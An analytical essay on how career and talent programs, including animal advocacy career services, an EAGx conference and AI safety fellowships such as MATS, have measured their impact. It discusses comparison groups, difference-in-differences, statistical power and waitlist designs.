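BlueDot Impact also used LinkedIn to count its graduates in AI safety, but it looked only at people it had offered places. Searching for both groups makes the method useful here. It doesn't depend on people replying to a survey, and they don't usually edit their employment history to please a career adviser. The commenter wanted Animal Advocacy Careers to use it to follow the same applicants for longer.

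However, someone has to judge whether a new role is better for animals than the old one. Animal Advocacy Careers acknowledged that this was subjective, and the commenter recommended an outside rater who didn't know which applicants had been invited. The follow-up was also short, and a person who decides in month three to leave a marketing job may still be there in month ten. LinkedIn shows where people work more reliably than it shows changes in their plans, so it may miss much of a career service's effect in the first year.

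Profiles can also be missing or out of date. This matters little if it is equally common in both groups, and an evaluator can partly prevent it by admitting only people who already have a profile to the trial, as the commenter suggested. But a career service might prompt its participants to update their profiles. By 2022 the course had a LinkedIn group, which could easily have prompted later participants to do so. Searching employers' staff pages as well would reduce this risk.

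### What the trials cost and how the organization used them

The calls took about 15 weeks of full-time work to set up and run, and the course took about 10. The course also attracted far more applicants, so the calls took around 3.5 times as much staff time per applicant. Animal Advocacy Careers guessed that the calls did slightly more for each participant, but that the course was slightly more cost-effective overall.

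The trials are much weaker evidence for comparing the call with the course than for comparing either one with nothing. Applicants chose which service to apply for, and those who wanted a call tended to know more about effective altruism already. About 73% of the course applicants were women, compared with 56% of the call applicants. The commenter objected that the discussion of cost-effectiveness went further than the evidence allowed. Randomly assigning a single pool of applicants to a call, the course or neither would have given a fairer comparison.

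Animal Advocacy Careers wrote in its review of 2020 that it would not randomly refuse half the applicants again, although it did not yet have the final results. The number of participants in most of its services had been slightly disappointing that year, partly because of the control groups. Refusing applicants to the course was especially wasteful, because adding another student cost almost nothing. But a fellowship with 30 places and 600 applicants has to reject 570 people anyway, so a lottery among the borderline candidates would change who gets a place but not how many people do.

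Animal Advocacy Careers later went back to asking people what difference it had made. Its *Program 1 achievements* (2022) describes a new measure in which one unit roughly equals the impact of producing a top candidate from nowhere and getting that person an average job at an effective animal advocacy nonprofit. From 2022, the organization based its estimates for the course on interviews with people who had found jobs. For 2021, it made rougher inferences from the trial. It credited the course with 5 units in total, although it knew of more than 50 participants who had found a relevant job, internship or volunteer role within six months of signing up. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 5 units cover only paid jobs and take account of their importance. Even so, the organization clearly didn't believe that most of those 50 people owed their roles to the course.

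Interviewers asked each person how they had been looking for work and whether they had come across the job anywhere else. This is better than asking alumni to guess whether they would have entered the field, but it can show whether someone would have found a particular job rather than whether they would have entered the field. One law graduate found a job through the organization's job board and had never heard of the employer before. She had also spent about a year applying only for roles relevant to animal advocacy, and had reached the final stage for one of them. She might not have found this job without the job board, but she could well have found another in the same field. A control group would show how often similar people found jobs in the field without the organization's help.

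The trial still influenced Animal Advocacy Careers' decisions. By 2022, the organization estimated from it that calls open to any applicant were about half as effective as the course for the same amount of staff time, and it began trying group coaching and calls with more promising candidates instead. That estimate was little more than an informed guess, because the results of both trials were so uncertain.

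### The EAGx conference study

Organizations that are unwilling to reject people at random can still follow some who didn't take part. Fodor and Tidmarsh did this for EAGxAustralia 2023, a conference they had helped organize. EAGx conferences are effective altruism events that local teams run with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The centre usually evaluates them by asking attendees what they gained, such as how many new connections they made. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspected that people who had enjoyed a conference would exaggerate its benefits.

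The researchers asked 21 questions about people's recent behavior and current views, rather than asking what the EAGx conference had done for them. Attendees answered shortly before the conference in September 2023 and again about six months later. The comparison group came mainly from the mailing list and Facebook groups of effective altruism in Australia. In the first survey, 65 attendees and 69 non-attendees responded, of whom 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees also completed the second.

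The two groups were quite different before the conference. Attendees had gone to an average of 5.7 effective altruism events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for non-attendees. Attendees also had more friends in the movement they knew well enough to ask for a favor, 12.9 compared with 4.9. They had donated much less money, perhaps because more of them were students. Comparing the groups only after the conference would have mixed these differences with the conference's effects.

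### Difference-in-differences

Fodor and Tidmarsh therefore compared how much each group had changed. The estimate is:

effect = (attendees after − attendees before) − (non-attendees after − non-attendees before)

This is a difference-in-differences estimate. The first bracket includes the effect of the conference and of anything else that changed for attendees over those months. The second bracket approximates the changes that would have happened anyway.

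As with the comparison planned for the 2011 rationality minicamp, the estimate is right only if the groups are on parallel paths, meaning that both would have changed by the same amount anyway. The donation figures show what happens when they aren't. The amounts below are average donations over six months, in Australian dollars:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 839 | 882 | +43 |
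| Non-attendees | 2,430 | 1,167 | −1,263 |

The difference between the two changes is $1,306, and one that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Fodor and Tidmarsh did not believe the literal reading, that the conference stopped attendees from halving their donations, and looked for another explanation. Some Australians make one large donation each year just before the tax year ends in June. The September survey covered the previous six months, including those donations, while the March survey missed them. Removing the likely annual donors reduced the difference to $341, which was no longer significant.

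Fodor and Tidmarsh blame the wording of the question. Attendees answered the same question, but the wording distorted the comparison because the non-attendees included more people who made large annual donations, and their recorded donations were bound to fall. The starting gap in donations was a sign that the groups contained different kinds of people, whose recorded donations then changed differently.

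### How much the null result shows

No other measure showed a significant difference. Attendees and non-attendees both changed very little in six months. Fodor and Tidmarsh concluded that they could rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures. They also took the results as evidence against the idea that conferences merely keep people from drifting away, since the non-attendees had not drifted away either.

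That second argument again assumes parallel paths. One reader pointed out that if a community is not growing, on average its most involved members will become less involved over time and its less involved members more so. People may also sign up for a conference when their interest is unusually high. Suppose attendees would have dropped from 5.7 events to 5 without the conference but stayed at 5.7 because of it, while non-attendees stayed at 3.1. The difference-in-differences would be zero, even though the conference had an effect of 0.7 events per attendee.

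The two groups dropped out between surveys at almost the same rate, about 42%, so one obvious warning sign of differential attrition is absent. But about 23% of attendees had answered the first survey, compared with only around 5% of the people the organizers tried to reach for the comparison group. Fodor and Tidmarsh recognized that those few may have answered because they were especially engaged at the time. A later decline in their engagement would make the conference look better than it was. This bias is opposite to the one the reader described, and we can't tell from the data which is larger.

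The study was also small. Another commenter calculated that it had about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on its answer scales, which is roughly what would appear if one person in five moved up a step. An 80% chance would have required about 200 people in each group. Fodor and Tidmarsh took the clear differences between the groups before the conference as evidence that the survey could have detected the conference's effects. But those differences, such as having 13 friends in the movement instead of 5, reflect years of involvement and are larger than would be expected from one weekend.

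A member of the Centre for Effective Altruism's events team welcomed the study but did not expect it to change the centre's view of how conferences work. The centre thinks much of the value comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator. If one attendee in ten had such an experience, that would be only about four of the 38 who answered both surveys, and they would hardly affect average event attendance or podcast listening. This is a fair defense of the conferences against this study, but it would be more persuasive if the centre had counted such cases and estimated how many would have happened anyway.

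### What the admission decisions could have added

The organizers had a list of everyone who applied to the conference, and the rejected applicants would have been a better comparison group than a mailing list, because a temporary peak in interest at the time of applying would have affected accepted and rejected applicants alike. Putting the first survey in the application form would also have given the organizers answers from all applicants before anyone knew the decision. Fodor and Tidmarsh propose something close to this, with the first survey as part of registration and a partial refund for people who complete the second.

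They also contacted people who were accepted to the conference but didn't attend. These people would have been similar to the attendees in most respects, but there were too few to analyze separately. Collecting such cases across many conferences would help, although someone who cancels because of a new job may differ from an attendee in ways that affect the outcomes being measured.

For larger conferences, Fodor and Tidmarsh recommend taking about sixty applicants on the borderline of acceptance and admitting half of them at random. The study would then not have to assume that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the conference. One reader objected that borderline applicants would not include the most committed people, and proposed selecting 30 extra people, then excluding 30 at random from the whole list. The reader conceded that this might exclude speakers and volunteers.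 One of the organizers replied that the loss from turning away highly qualified people would be too great. Another reader thought a good answer about the value of these events would justify it.

Sixty people would not be enough for either version. Under the assumptions in the commenter's calculation, a study with 30 people in each group would have about a one in five chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points, even if everyone responded. Reaching 200 in each group would take seven conferences with complete follow-up, or twelve if people dropped out as often as they did in Australia.

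## The 2026 audit of seventeen AI safety programs

AI safety programs have published nothing like the animal advocacy trials or the EAGx comparison. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviewed what 17 of them say publicly about their results. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs.

Seven of the 17 are research fellowships (MATS, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, Astra, Anthropic Fellows, MARS and ERA Cambridge). The others are two part-time research programs (SPAR and AI Safety Camp), two policy fellowships (Talos and Horizon), the ARENA bootcamp, BlueDot Impact, Apart Research, the Global Challenges Project, Kairos, and Pathfinder, which supports student group organizers. Kairos runs SPAR and Pathfinder, so the 17 entries are not all separate organizations.

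Thomas-Walters used AI to search for outcome claims and extract the figures, then checked each figure against the live page. The counts were:

| What the program has published | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to its main figure | 2 |
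| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

Checking the figures guards against invented ones, but the search could still have missed a report. However, people from MATS and ML4Good joined the discussion of the audit, and nobody there pointed to a comparison it had overlooked. The audit is probably right that no program has published a comparison, though some may have made one privately.

Many of the claims are hard to interpret even as plain placement rates. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs' claim that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security appears only in recruitment posts, and Talos's figure of 58 out of 83 appears only in a donation appeal. Thomas-Walters also found that some organizations' figures differed from one page to another, and attributed this to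 updates rather than dishonesty.

Funders have put at least $70 million into these programs, and Kairos recently raised another $50 million. Its announcement mentioned a "shallow retrospective" that had identified around 80 people who got into full-time roles. The audit describes this as a study of around 80 people, but 80 is the number who got roles, which can't be judged without knowing how many people took part.

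Thomas-Walters concluded that the programs with the most money shared the least detail. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The pattern has at least one large exception, MATS. Ryan Kidd of MATS said it has the most money of these programs, and the audit counts it among the most transparent. Kidd suggested that AI Safety Camp paid for an assessment because it was struggling to raise funds, while better-funded programs had little reason to. This would help explain the pattern, since a program that can raise $35 million without a published evaluation has little to gain from publishing one that might be unfavorable.

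The audit also overstates how easy a study would be for some programs. Thomas-Walters writes that all 17 score applicants numerically and reject a large majority of them. But BlueDot Impact accepted most of its applicants in 2022, so it had fewer rejected applicants than accepted ones to compare.

### Asking alumni what would have happened

Every program that addresses what would have happened without it does so by asking its participants. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) responded. It reported that 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" may mean little more than that the respondent couldn't rule it out.

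The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this perhaps the most important finding in the report, reasoning that people willing to do a fellowship unpaid would probably have entered alignment research anyway. The program might then be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. That is possible, but willingness to attend unpaid is weak evidence for it because the alumni answered after attending MATS. Some may have been willing to forgo the money because the fellowship had helped them so much.

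A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has 123 responses but the same limitation. *Where do MATS alumni go*, which analyzes the responses, describes the sample as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni. It treats what respondents attribute to MATS as their own view rather than a controlled estimate.

After assembling profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, Chris Clay publicly asked in January 2024 for someone to work out what share of them would have entered the field without a fellowship. Thomas-Walters found no sign that anyone had. Collecting more alumni profiles wouldn't make it possible to estimate that share, because the profiles include no one who was turned away.

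### BlueDot Impact's look at rejected applicants

BlueDot Impact came closer in 2024, when it reviewed how it had chosen participants for that March's alignment course. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) describes looking up a few rejected applicants who had shown strong skills in their applications. Their LinkedIn profiles suggested that they were now seriously trying to enter AI safety or had already succeeded. Jones concluded that BlueDot Impact probably should have accepted them.

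The same facts are less encouraging about what the course achieves, because these people were entering the field without it. But Jones doesn't say how many profiles there were or how they were chosen, so we can't tell how common such people were. The check also took place only a few months after the decisions.

The review contains better evidence on whether the ratings separated strong applicants from weaker ones. BlueDot Impact rated each applicant from "strong no" to "strong yes". Of the participants rated "strong yes", 14% submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others, and 28% missed at most one session, compared with 30% of the others. But discussion leaders singled out 11% of the "strong yes" group as especially promising, compared with 5% of the others.

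If the ratings predict so poorly who does well, accepted and rejected applicants with similar ratings may have had similar prospects. But all these figures come from people who got in, and they measure performance on the course rather than later careers. Jones also heard in interviews that many top-rated participants were busy people in senior jobs, some of whom skipped the project because their work already resembled it. Their ratings could still have been good predictors of a career in AI safety.

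BlueDot Impact could have learned more from applicants it rated "neutral". It accepted some of them, who made up 25% of the people on the course, and rejected others, partly because it had too few discussion leaders. Looking up everyone with that rating, instead of a few rejected applicants, would have produced a real comparison, though an imperfect one, because a second review decided which "neutral" applicants got places.

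### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams that spend a few weeks on a research project with a mentor. Its organizers commissioned the research firm Arb Research to assess it, and Holton (2024) reports the results in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*. Arb was not fully independent of the camp, because one of its co-founders, Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and appears in the report as a typical example of the researchers it produced.

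Arb Research traced the careers of 101 people from three camps. It found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published on it since, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left 8 who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. A survey of all past participants gave a similar impression but drew only 24 replies from 249 people. Four of the 24 called the camp pivotal. Arb estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

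Arb cautioned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who seem much more involved afterward may not have needed it. This caveat applies to nearly every program in the audit. Excluding people with research experience only partly solves the problem, because a keen applicant without experience might also have found another way into the field. Excluding them could also remove people whom the camp did bring over from other kinds of AI research.

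The caveat matters most at the top of the camp's proposed budget range, which was $300,000 a year for about 100 people, or $3,000 each. At that budget, each new researcher costs about $14,000 if the camp deserves credit for all 21 people, $38,000 if it deserves credit for 8, and $76,000 if half of those 8 would have entered the field anyway. Arb judged that the camp would cost no more than a year of grant-funded training, which it estimated at $53,000 per person. That conclusion holds under the first two assumptions but not the third. At the bottom of the range, $60,000 a year, it holds under all three.

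Arb had no comparison group, so it couldn't choose between these figures. If it had also looked up 101 similar applicants who didn't attend and found that 12 had started publishing, the best estimate would be that the camp was responsible for about 9 of the 21. Holton had expected virtually everyone to be on a path into the field already, and was surprised to find several clear cases of people who seemed to have changed course. These cases are some evidence that the camp had an effect, but something else could have caused the changes.

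### Jobs that someone else would have filled

A program adds someone to the field only if that person would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. The audit raises this problem, which even a good comparison of applicants would not solve. If fellows take jobs that narrowly rejected applicants would otherwise have had, the comparison can be badly misleading.

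Suppose 50 fellows and 50 near-misses are competing for 40 jobs. Without the fellowship, 20 people from each group would get one. With it, 30 fellows and 10 near-misses do. The gap between the groups is 40 percentage points, twice the fellowship's effect on the fellows' own chances. The number of people working in the field hasn't changed.

The program might still be useful in that case. Employers may get better-trained staff, and one reader of the audit pointed out that a fellowship also saves them the work of identifying good candidates. To find out, Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an appointment, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. The only organization the audit found doing anything similar is 80,000 Hours, which reports 15 placements where the employer had not otherwise been considering the person.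 Even those reports don't show whether the employer would have found someone just as good.

### What has changed since the audit

None of the 17 programs appears to have published a comparison by early December 2026. Kidd said MATS was working on an updated impact analysis but did not mention rejected applicants.

The clearest response came from ML4Good, which was not among the 17. It said the audit had prompted it to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a survey response rate, an attempt to allow for people who didn't reply, a full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, but not before running the bootcamps. It has no comparison group yet and says it aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. It usually interviews about 40 people for 20 places,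 so it rejects about 20 interviewees per bootcamp.

Kidd said that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety programs, had carried out several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact and had never shared them. Kidd assumed that it had done the same for its other large grantees. If so, the field has had more scrutiny than the audit could show, but outsiders cannot tell whether the investigators looked at rejected applicants or relied on alumni surveys and expert judgment.

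Coefficient Giving has published a review of its grants to career programs, many of them outside effective altruism. It expects each dollar to produce about $5,500 of social benefit, but calls the estimates early and uncertain. Any such figure depends on an assumption about how many participants would have changed careers without help. Coefficient Giving also reports that grant applicants vary widely in how they monitor their outcomes, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards.

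### Admission by lottery

Thomas-Walters proposed a retrospective study of past applicants near the admission cutoff. A reader with a background in global health wanted stronger evidence and suggested that MATS randomize admission among its best applicants for one round. Much of the argument that followed was about randomizing admission.

Kidd's main objection was that mentors choose the fellows. MATS doesn't pay the mentors, they are harder to find than good fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the strongest candidates. MATS can't make them accept anyone else, and trying could drive them away. This is a good reason not to choose fellows at random from the whole pool of qualified applicants. The objection is weaker when a mentor has one place left and can't decide between two people, because the mentor then loses nothing by tossing a coin. Such ties might be rare, though,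 and it could take many rounds to collect enough of them.

Kidd also argued that every cohort counts, because AGI (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) may be only a few years away, and slightly weaker fellows could waste the time of important mentors. How much a lottery would weaken a cohort depends on how well the selectors can tell borderline candidates apart. The audit cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average hardly changed between the first rating and a later one, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The researcher had at first rated one of the two eventual stars below average. Judgments that change this much are a poor guide to whether the 60th candidate is better than the 61st. They may still be good enough to distinguish the 10th from the 200th, so a lottery should leave out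 the clear favorites.

Leaving them out would also deal with the most serious complaint about fairness. One reader called it "a bit savage" that the best applicant could lose a place to chance at a critical point in their career. Another replied that a lottery is fair if the ranking is mostly noise and the program explains the rules before anyone applies. The second view is more convincing for borderline candidates. If reviewers can't tell them apart, the existing process already leaves the decision partly to luck, and may add the reviewers' biases. But a program that believes in its ranking can't honestly make this argument.

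The same reader suggested giving the losers a certificate saying that they had qualified for the cohort and lost the draw. This would be kind and might help them find jobs, but it would change what the trial measures. Fellows benefit partly because employers treat admission as a sign of quality. If the losers can show the same sign, the gap between the groups reflects mainly the training, mentoring and contacts. That version might suit a program that wants to know whether its teaching works, but it would not suit a funder that wants to know the effect of the whole program.

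Another suggestion was to assign applicants at random to one program or another. This is easier to defend because nobody in the study would go without training, but it would only show which program was better, not whether either one worked.

### Comparisons without a lottery

Thomas-Walters replied to Kidd that a shortage of time was a reason to prefer the retrospective study, since it would not require a mentor to accept anyone or make any cohort worse. This seems right, because the objections about mentors, weaker cohorts and fairness all concern changes to admission decisions, and a study of past applicants would not change those decisions.

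Kidd also pointed out that the most important results, such as new organizations and senior appointments, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear. A new trial would have to wait for them, but enough time has already passed for past cohorts, since the four programs that MATS surveyed in 2024 ended no later than the summer of 2023.

Kidd also said that MATS mainly aims to speed up careers, not to bring in people who would otherwise never have been hired. This should affect which outcome an evaluator chooses, but it is no reason to avoid a comparison. Thomas-Walters noted that time to a first job in the field is easy to observe. Suppose that 60% of both fellows and near-misses are working in the field two years after the decision, but those fellows started at month 8 on average and those near-misses at month 14. Counting the people employed at two years would show no effect. Counting months of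 work gives 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 months per fellow and 0.6 × 10 = 6 per near-miss, a gain of 3.6 months for each person admitted.

Alumni surveys are a poor substitute for this measurement. In the MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the program had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These figures cover publications rather than jobs, and they depend on each person's guess about how long the work would have taken elsewhere.

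Kidd also argued that the strongest fellows would have taken a job at a leading organization if they could have gotten one, since MATS pays less and carries less prestige. This suggests that MATS was their best option at the time, but it doesn't show where they would have been a year later, after another program or a few more applications.

A deeper objection is that the outcome that matters can't be observed. MATS exists to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, and Kidd warned that jobs and publications may be highly misleading signs of progress toward that. Researchers disagree even about whether some well-known alignment techniques have made AI safer. But the objection applies as much to placement rates, which the programs publish, as to comparisons of admitted and rejected applicants. Such a comparison could show that a fellowship brings people into the field, but not that their work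 there does any good.

For the same reason, Kidd doubted that an independent evaluator would do better than Coefficient Giving, whose staff understand the research. An evaluator needs that knowledge to judge whether a paper matters, but not to find out whether someone works at a safety organization. Kidd still supported the idea of an independent evaluator for AI safety, and said that the only obstacle to funding one was a conflict of interest.

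Most alumni reports in MATS's own survey were positive, but one alumnus wrote that the experience had slowed their interest and involvement in AI safety, and another was less than 70% sure that moving into technical research because of MATS had been a good thing. A program can also do harm by using up mentors' time on people who didn't need it. These points give some reason to doubt one reader's objection to the evaluation, which was that the programs obviously work, or at least do no harm, and that the money would be better spent on improving them. Programs can also use evaluations to improve. Leaf, which runs fellowships meant to influence people's university and career plans, gave its residential programs lower priority after a follow-up study of one of them had disappointing results, according to its *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*.

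Surveying rejected applicants would cost little by the standards of the field. The reader from global health suggested paying them $50 each to say what they are doing now. For 500 people, that would be $25,000, or 0.05% of what Kairos raised, excluding the cost of analysis.

Past applicants gave programs their information to get a place, not to take part in research. Thomas-Walters says that a program studying them would need either their consent or a documented legal justification, and would have to hide their identities in the analysis. Future application forms could ask for permission.

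The other is that a program could run the comparison privately and publish only a flattering result. The same reader raised this danger, and CFAR's trial shows that results can go unpublished even without bad intentions. Thomas-Walters recommended publicly registering the outcomes and analysis plan before anyone sees the data, and having someone who doesn't know which applicants got in decide who counts as working in AI safety.

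## MATS: what its application scores and waitlist could show

The credibility of a study of past applicants depends on what the program recorded when it chose among them. MATS has the most detailed known records of any AI safety program. In an analysis dated 10 May 2026, MATS (2026) used application data from five cohorts, mentors' evaluations of fellows and a list of alumni publications to plan how it would choose its autumn fellows. The analysis has no named author and is not on MATS's main website, but someone working for MATS almost certainly wrote it, because it uses applicants' files and mentors' private ratings, lists faults in MATS's forms and recommends changes for the next round.

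MATS wanted to know whether it was selecting applicants well, and it tracked later performance only for those it admitted. The same records could be used to compare admitted and rejected applicants if some step in the selection process separated similar applicants and largely determined which of them got a place.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

MATS calls a mentor, or a group of mentors who choose fellows together, a stream. Streams used to review their own applicants. Summer 2026 was the first cohort with a fully central review, which began with a language model screening out 212 of the 2,203 applicants. In the empirical track, by far the largest, the model then graded each person's skills, and MATS combined the grades into a composite score between 0 and 4:

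composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution combined machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. MATS also reduced the research grade by 15% if the applicant's experience was in a field adjacent to the streams they wanted, and by 40% if it was in a distant one. An applicant from a distant field with the top research grade of 4 therefore lost 0.8 points from the composite.

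MATS describes sending roughly the top 600 people to the final stage, but its own count across all tracks is 804. These applicants chose which streams to apply to, and each stream's mentors ranked the people they wanted. Across all streams, mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on the waitlist. Everyone on the waitlist therefore had a mentor willing to take them.

### Why the composite cutoff is a weak first stage

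The composite looks like a good running variable for a regression discontinuity because MATS recorded it before making offers and reviewers could not easily raise the grade of an applicant they favored. But applicants who cleared the cutoff only advanced to the final stage, where the streams passed over most of them. The figures below, from MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, divide the 1,683 empirical applicants into fifths by composite score.

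| Composite score | Reached the final stage | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 1% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 3% |
| Middle fifth | 31% | 3% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8% |
| Highest fifth | nearly 100% | 29% |

The cutoff seems to have fallen within the fourth fifth of applicants by score. Clearing it raised the chance of reaching the final stage from about 31% to nearly 100%, or by 69 percentage points. Streams ranked about 14% of the people from the fourth fifth who reached that stage, and 73% of all ranked applicants in the track received an offer. Clearing the cutoff therefore raised the chance of an offer by roughly 0.69 × 0.14 × 0.73, or 7 percentage points.

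Economists call this a weak first stage, meaning that the jump in participation at the cutoff is small. A fuzzy regression discontinuity divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in participation. Suppose everyone with an offer accepts and the fellowship raises a person's chance of working in AI safety by 20 points. Clearing the cutoff then raises that chance by only 0.07 × 20, or 1.4 points. With 335 applicants on each side, about 40% of whom work in the field, the standard error of the difference would be 3.8 points. Dividing by 0.07 gives a standard error of 54 points for the effect of the fellowship, which is far too large to detect a 20-point effect.

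More data would not solve this problem. If a score cutoff alone decided admission, 200 applicants would be enough for a usable estimate. Matching that precision at MATS would take about 40,000 applicants near the cutoff, but the five cohorts had only about 7,000 completed applications in total, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

A weak first stage also magnifies small biases. Applicants who reach the final stage may learn something from a work test or meet a mentor who later hires them. If these benefits add one point to the difference in outcomes at the cutoff, dividing by 0.07 adds 14 points to the estimated effect of the fellowship.

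MATS's data don't fully support its claims about low scorers. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* uses the 14 lowest scorers classed as reaching the final stage in the normal way to represent people who barely got through. No stream ranked any of them. But their average composite score was 0.06, while the applicants rejected before the final stage averaged 1.78. The 14 therefore can't have been just above the cutoff, and they had probably advanced through a different track.

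MATS also concluded that applicants in the bottom several tenths of the final-stage pool had essentially no chance, and that a minimum score at the 30th to 40th percentile would exclude nobody with a real chance. The figures in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradict this. Streams ranked 19% of applicants in the lowest tenth, 7% in the second, 30% in the third, 2% in the fourth and 28% in the fifth. A minimum at the 40th percentile would have excluded 33 of the 130 ranked people in that analysis.

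Exceptions to the cutoff may explain part of this pattern. MATS advanced 133 people because the language model had recommended them to particular streams, and another 14 because they scored highly on a coding test. Some trainees of Neel Nanda, a mentor with a separate selection process, also advanced despite low composite scores. We can learn little from these people's success about applicants who only just cleared the cutoff. But even if those applicants had done as well as the average person in the final stage, clearing the cutoff would have raised their chance of an offer by only about 9 percentage points.

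### The streams' own rankings

The line between an offer and the waitlist is much more useful, because it nearly determines who gets a place. If nobody on the waitlist got in later, comparing the 126 people with offers to the 63 without would give a standard error of about 8 points instead of 54. Even then, a single cohort could reliably detect only effects of about 21 points or more.

Each stream set its own cutoff, so an evaluator could compare the lowest-ranked person each stream accepted with the highest-ranked person it didn't, and average the results across streams. Both people would have wanted to work with the same mentor on the same kind of research. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that ranked at least five people each. The longest list had 24 names, and most had fewer than ten.

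Applicants rejected by one MATS stream can still get a place in another. Anthropic and OpenAI ran a joint stream that set applicants a five-hour research-engineering test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* shows that this stream rejected 80 people after the test, but that 29% of them were ranked by at least one stream. An evaluator who assumed that none of the 80 got the fellowship would be wrong about some of them. The evaluator can avoid this by recording who got a place anywhere in MATS, and treating a high rank in one stream as raising the chance of a place.

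MATS also checked how closely each stream's ranking followed the composite. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, which MATS took as a sign that streams look for very different things. That may be true, but the correlations are weak evidence for it, because their standard deviation is 0.42 and chance alone would produce about 0.41 with lists this short.

The average correlation, about 0.15, is more informative. It suggests that people at the top and bottom of a stream's list had fairly similar composites, so those with offers and those on the waitlist probably did too. The two groups may still have differed in ways that mattered, because mentors often also used work tests and interviews, and the composite includes nothing from either.

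### How a waitlist comparison works

A program with three places begins by making three offers. If one person declines, it offers the place to the fourth person on the list, and it continues down the list until the places are full. When the list is in random order, evaluators usually compare either people who received an offer in the first round with everyone else, or people who ever received an offer with people who never did.

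*Estimating the Effect of Treatments Allocated by Randomized Waiting Lists* (de Chaisemartin and Behaghel, 2020) shows that comparing people who ever received an offer with those who never did gives a biased estimate, even when offers are made in random order. Offers stop when someone accepts the last place, so the last person to receive one always accepts. As a result, people who would accept an offer are overrepresented in the group that received one.

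Their example has five applicants for three places, one of whom would decline. That person is equally likely to be anywhere on the list:

- Two times in five, the decliner is fourth or fifth. The first three people all accept, and half of the two people left over are accepters.
- Three times in five, the decliner is among the first three. The program makes four offers, three of the four people accept, and the one person left over is an accepter.

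On average, 85% of the people with offers accept them, but only 80% of the people without offers would have accepted one. If people who decline tend to have better options elsewhere, the groups with and without offers would have had different careers even without the program.

This bias becomes negligible on a list with hundreds of names, but not in a study that combines many short lists. Adding more short lists doesn't help, because each has the same imbalance. The usual way of combining lists makes the bias worse by giving more weight to lists where about half the applicants received offers. In the example, these are the lists where nobody declined an offer.

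De Chaisemartin and Behaghel corrected the imbalance by giving less weight to everyone who accepts. With three places, each accepter counts as two-thirds of a person, which has the same effect as removing one of them, and the share of accepters falls to 80% in both groups. They then averaged the results across lists, weighting each list by its number of applicants. When they reanalyzed a study of agricultural training in Liberia, the correction significantly changed the results for some outcomes. Of the 43 studies they found that used random waitlists, 22 had made the biased comparison.

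A study could instead compare people by whether they received a first-round offer. This comparison is unbiased because only the random order decides who gets those offers, but it is less precise. In the example, 80% of the people with first-round offers take part, and 30% of the others take part when places become available. The gap in participation is 50 points instead of 80, so the study would need about two and a half times as many people for the same precision.

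### What changes when mentors rank the list

Mentors ordered MATS's lists by preference rather than at random, so applicants who got early offers may have had better prospects from the start. Reweighting the accepters cannot remove that difference, so the comparison becomes an ordinary one between admitted applicants and near-misses.

The problem with accepters also remains. The last person to receive an offer accepted it, but the next person on the list might have taken a job by then and declined. On the day it fills the last place, MATS could ask everyone still waiting whether they would accept an offer. It would also need the date of each offer, because its published totals do not separate first-round offers from later ones.

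A small change to the process would create a random comparison without imposing fellows on mentors, which was Kidd's main objection to a lottery. Each stream would make offers to its first choices as usual, then name the other people it would be equally happy to take. MATS would put those names in random order and use the list to fill the places of people who declined. If a tenth of the 126 people with offers declined, about a dozen places in each cohort would go to randomly chosen people, which is too few for one cohort to show much.

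### How much noise in the scores helps

Without a random order, the comparison depends on how different the two groups were to begin with. Suppose MATS had ranked all 2,203 applicants on one normally distributed score, made offers to the top 126 and put the next 63 on the waitlist. On average, people with offers would have scored 2.1 standard deviations above everyone else, but only 0.5 above the waitlist.

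Multiplying these gaps by the correlation between the score and later success gives the expected difference in success if MATS had admitted nobody. This is the selection bias, shown here in standard deviations of success:

| Correlation of score with success | Offers compared with everyone else | Offers compared with waitlist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.11 |

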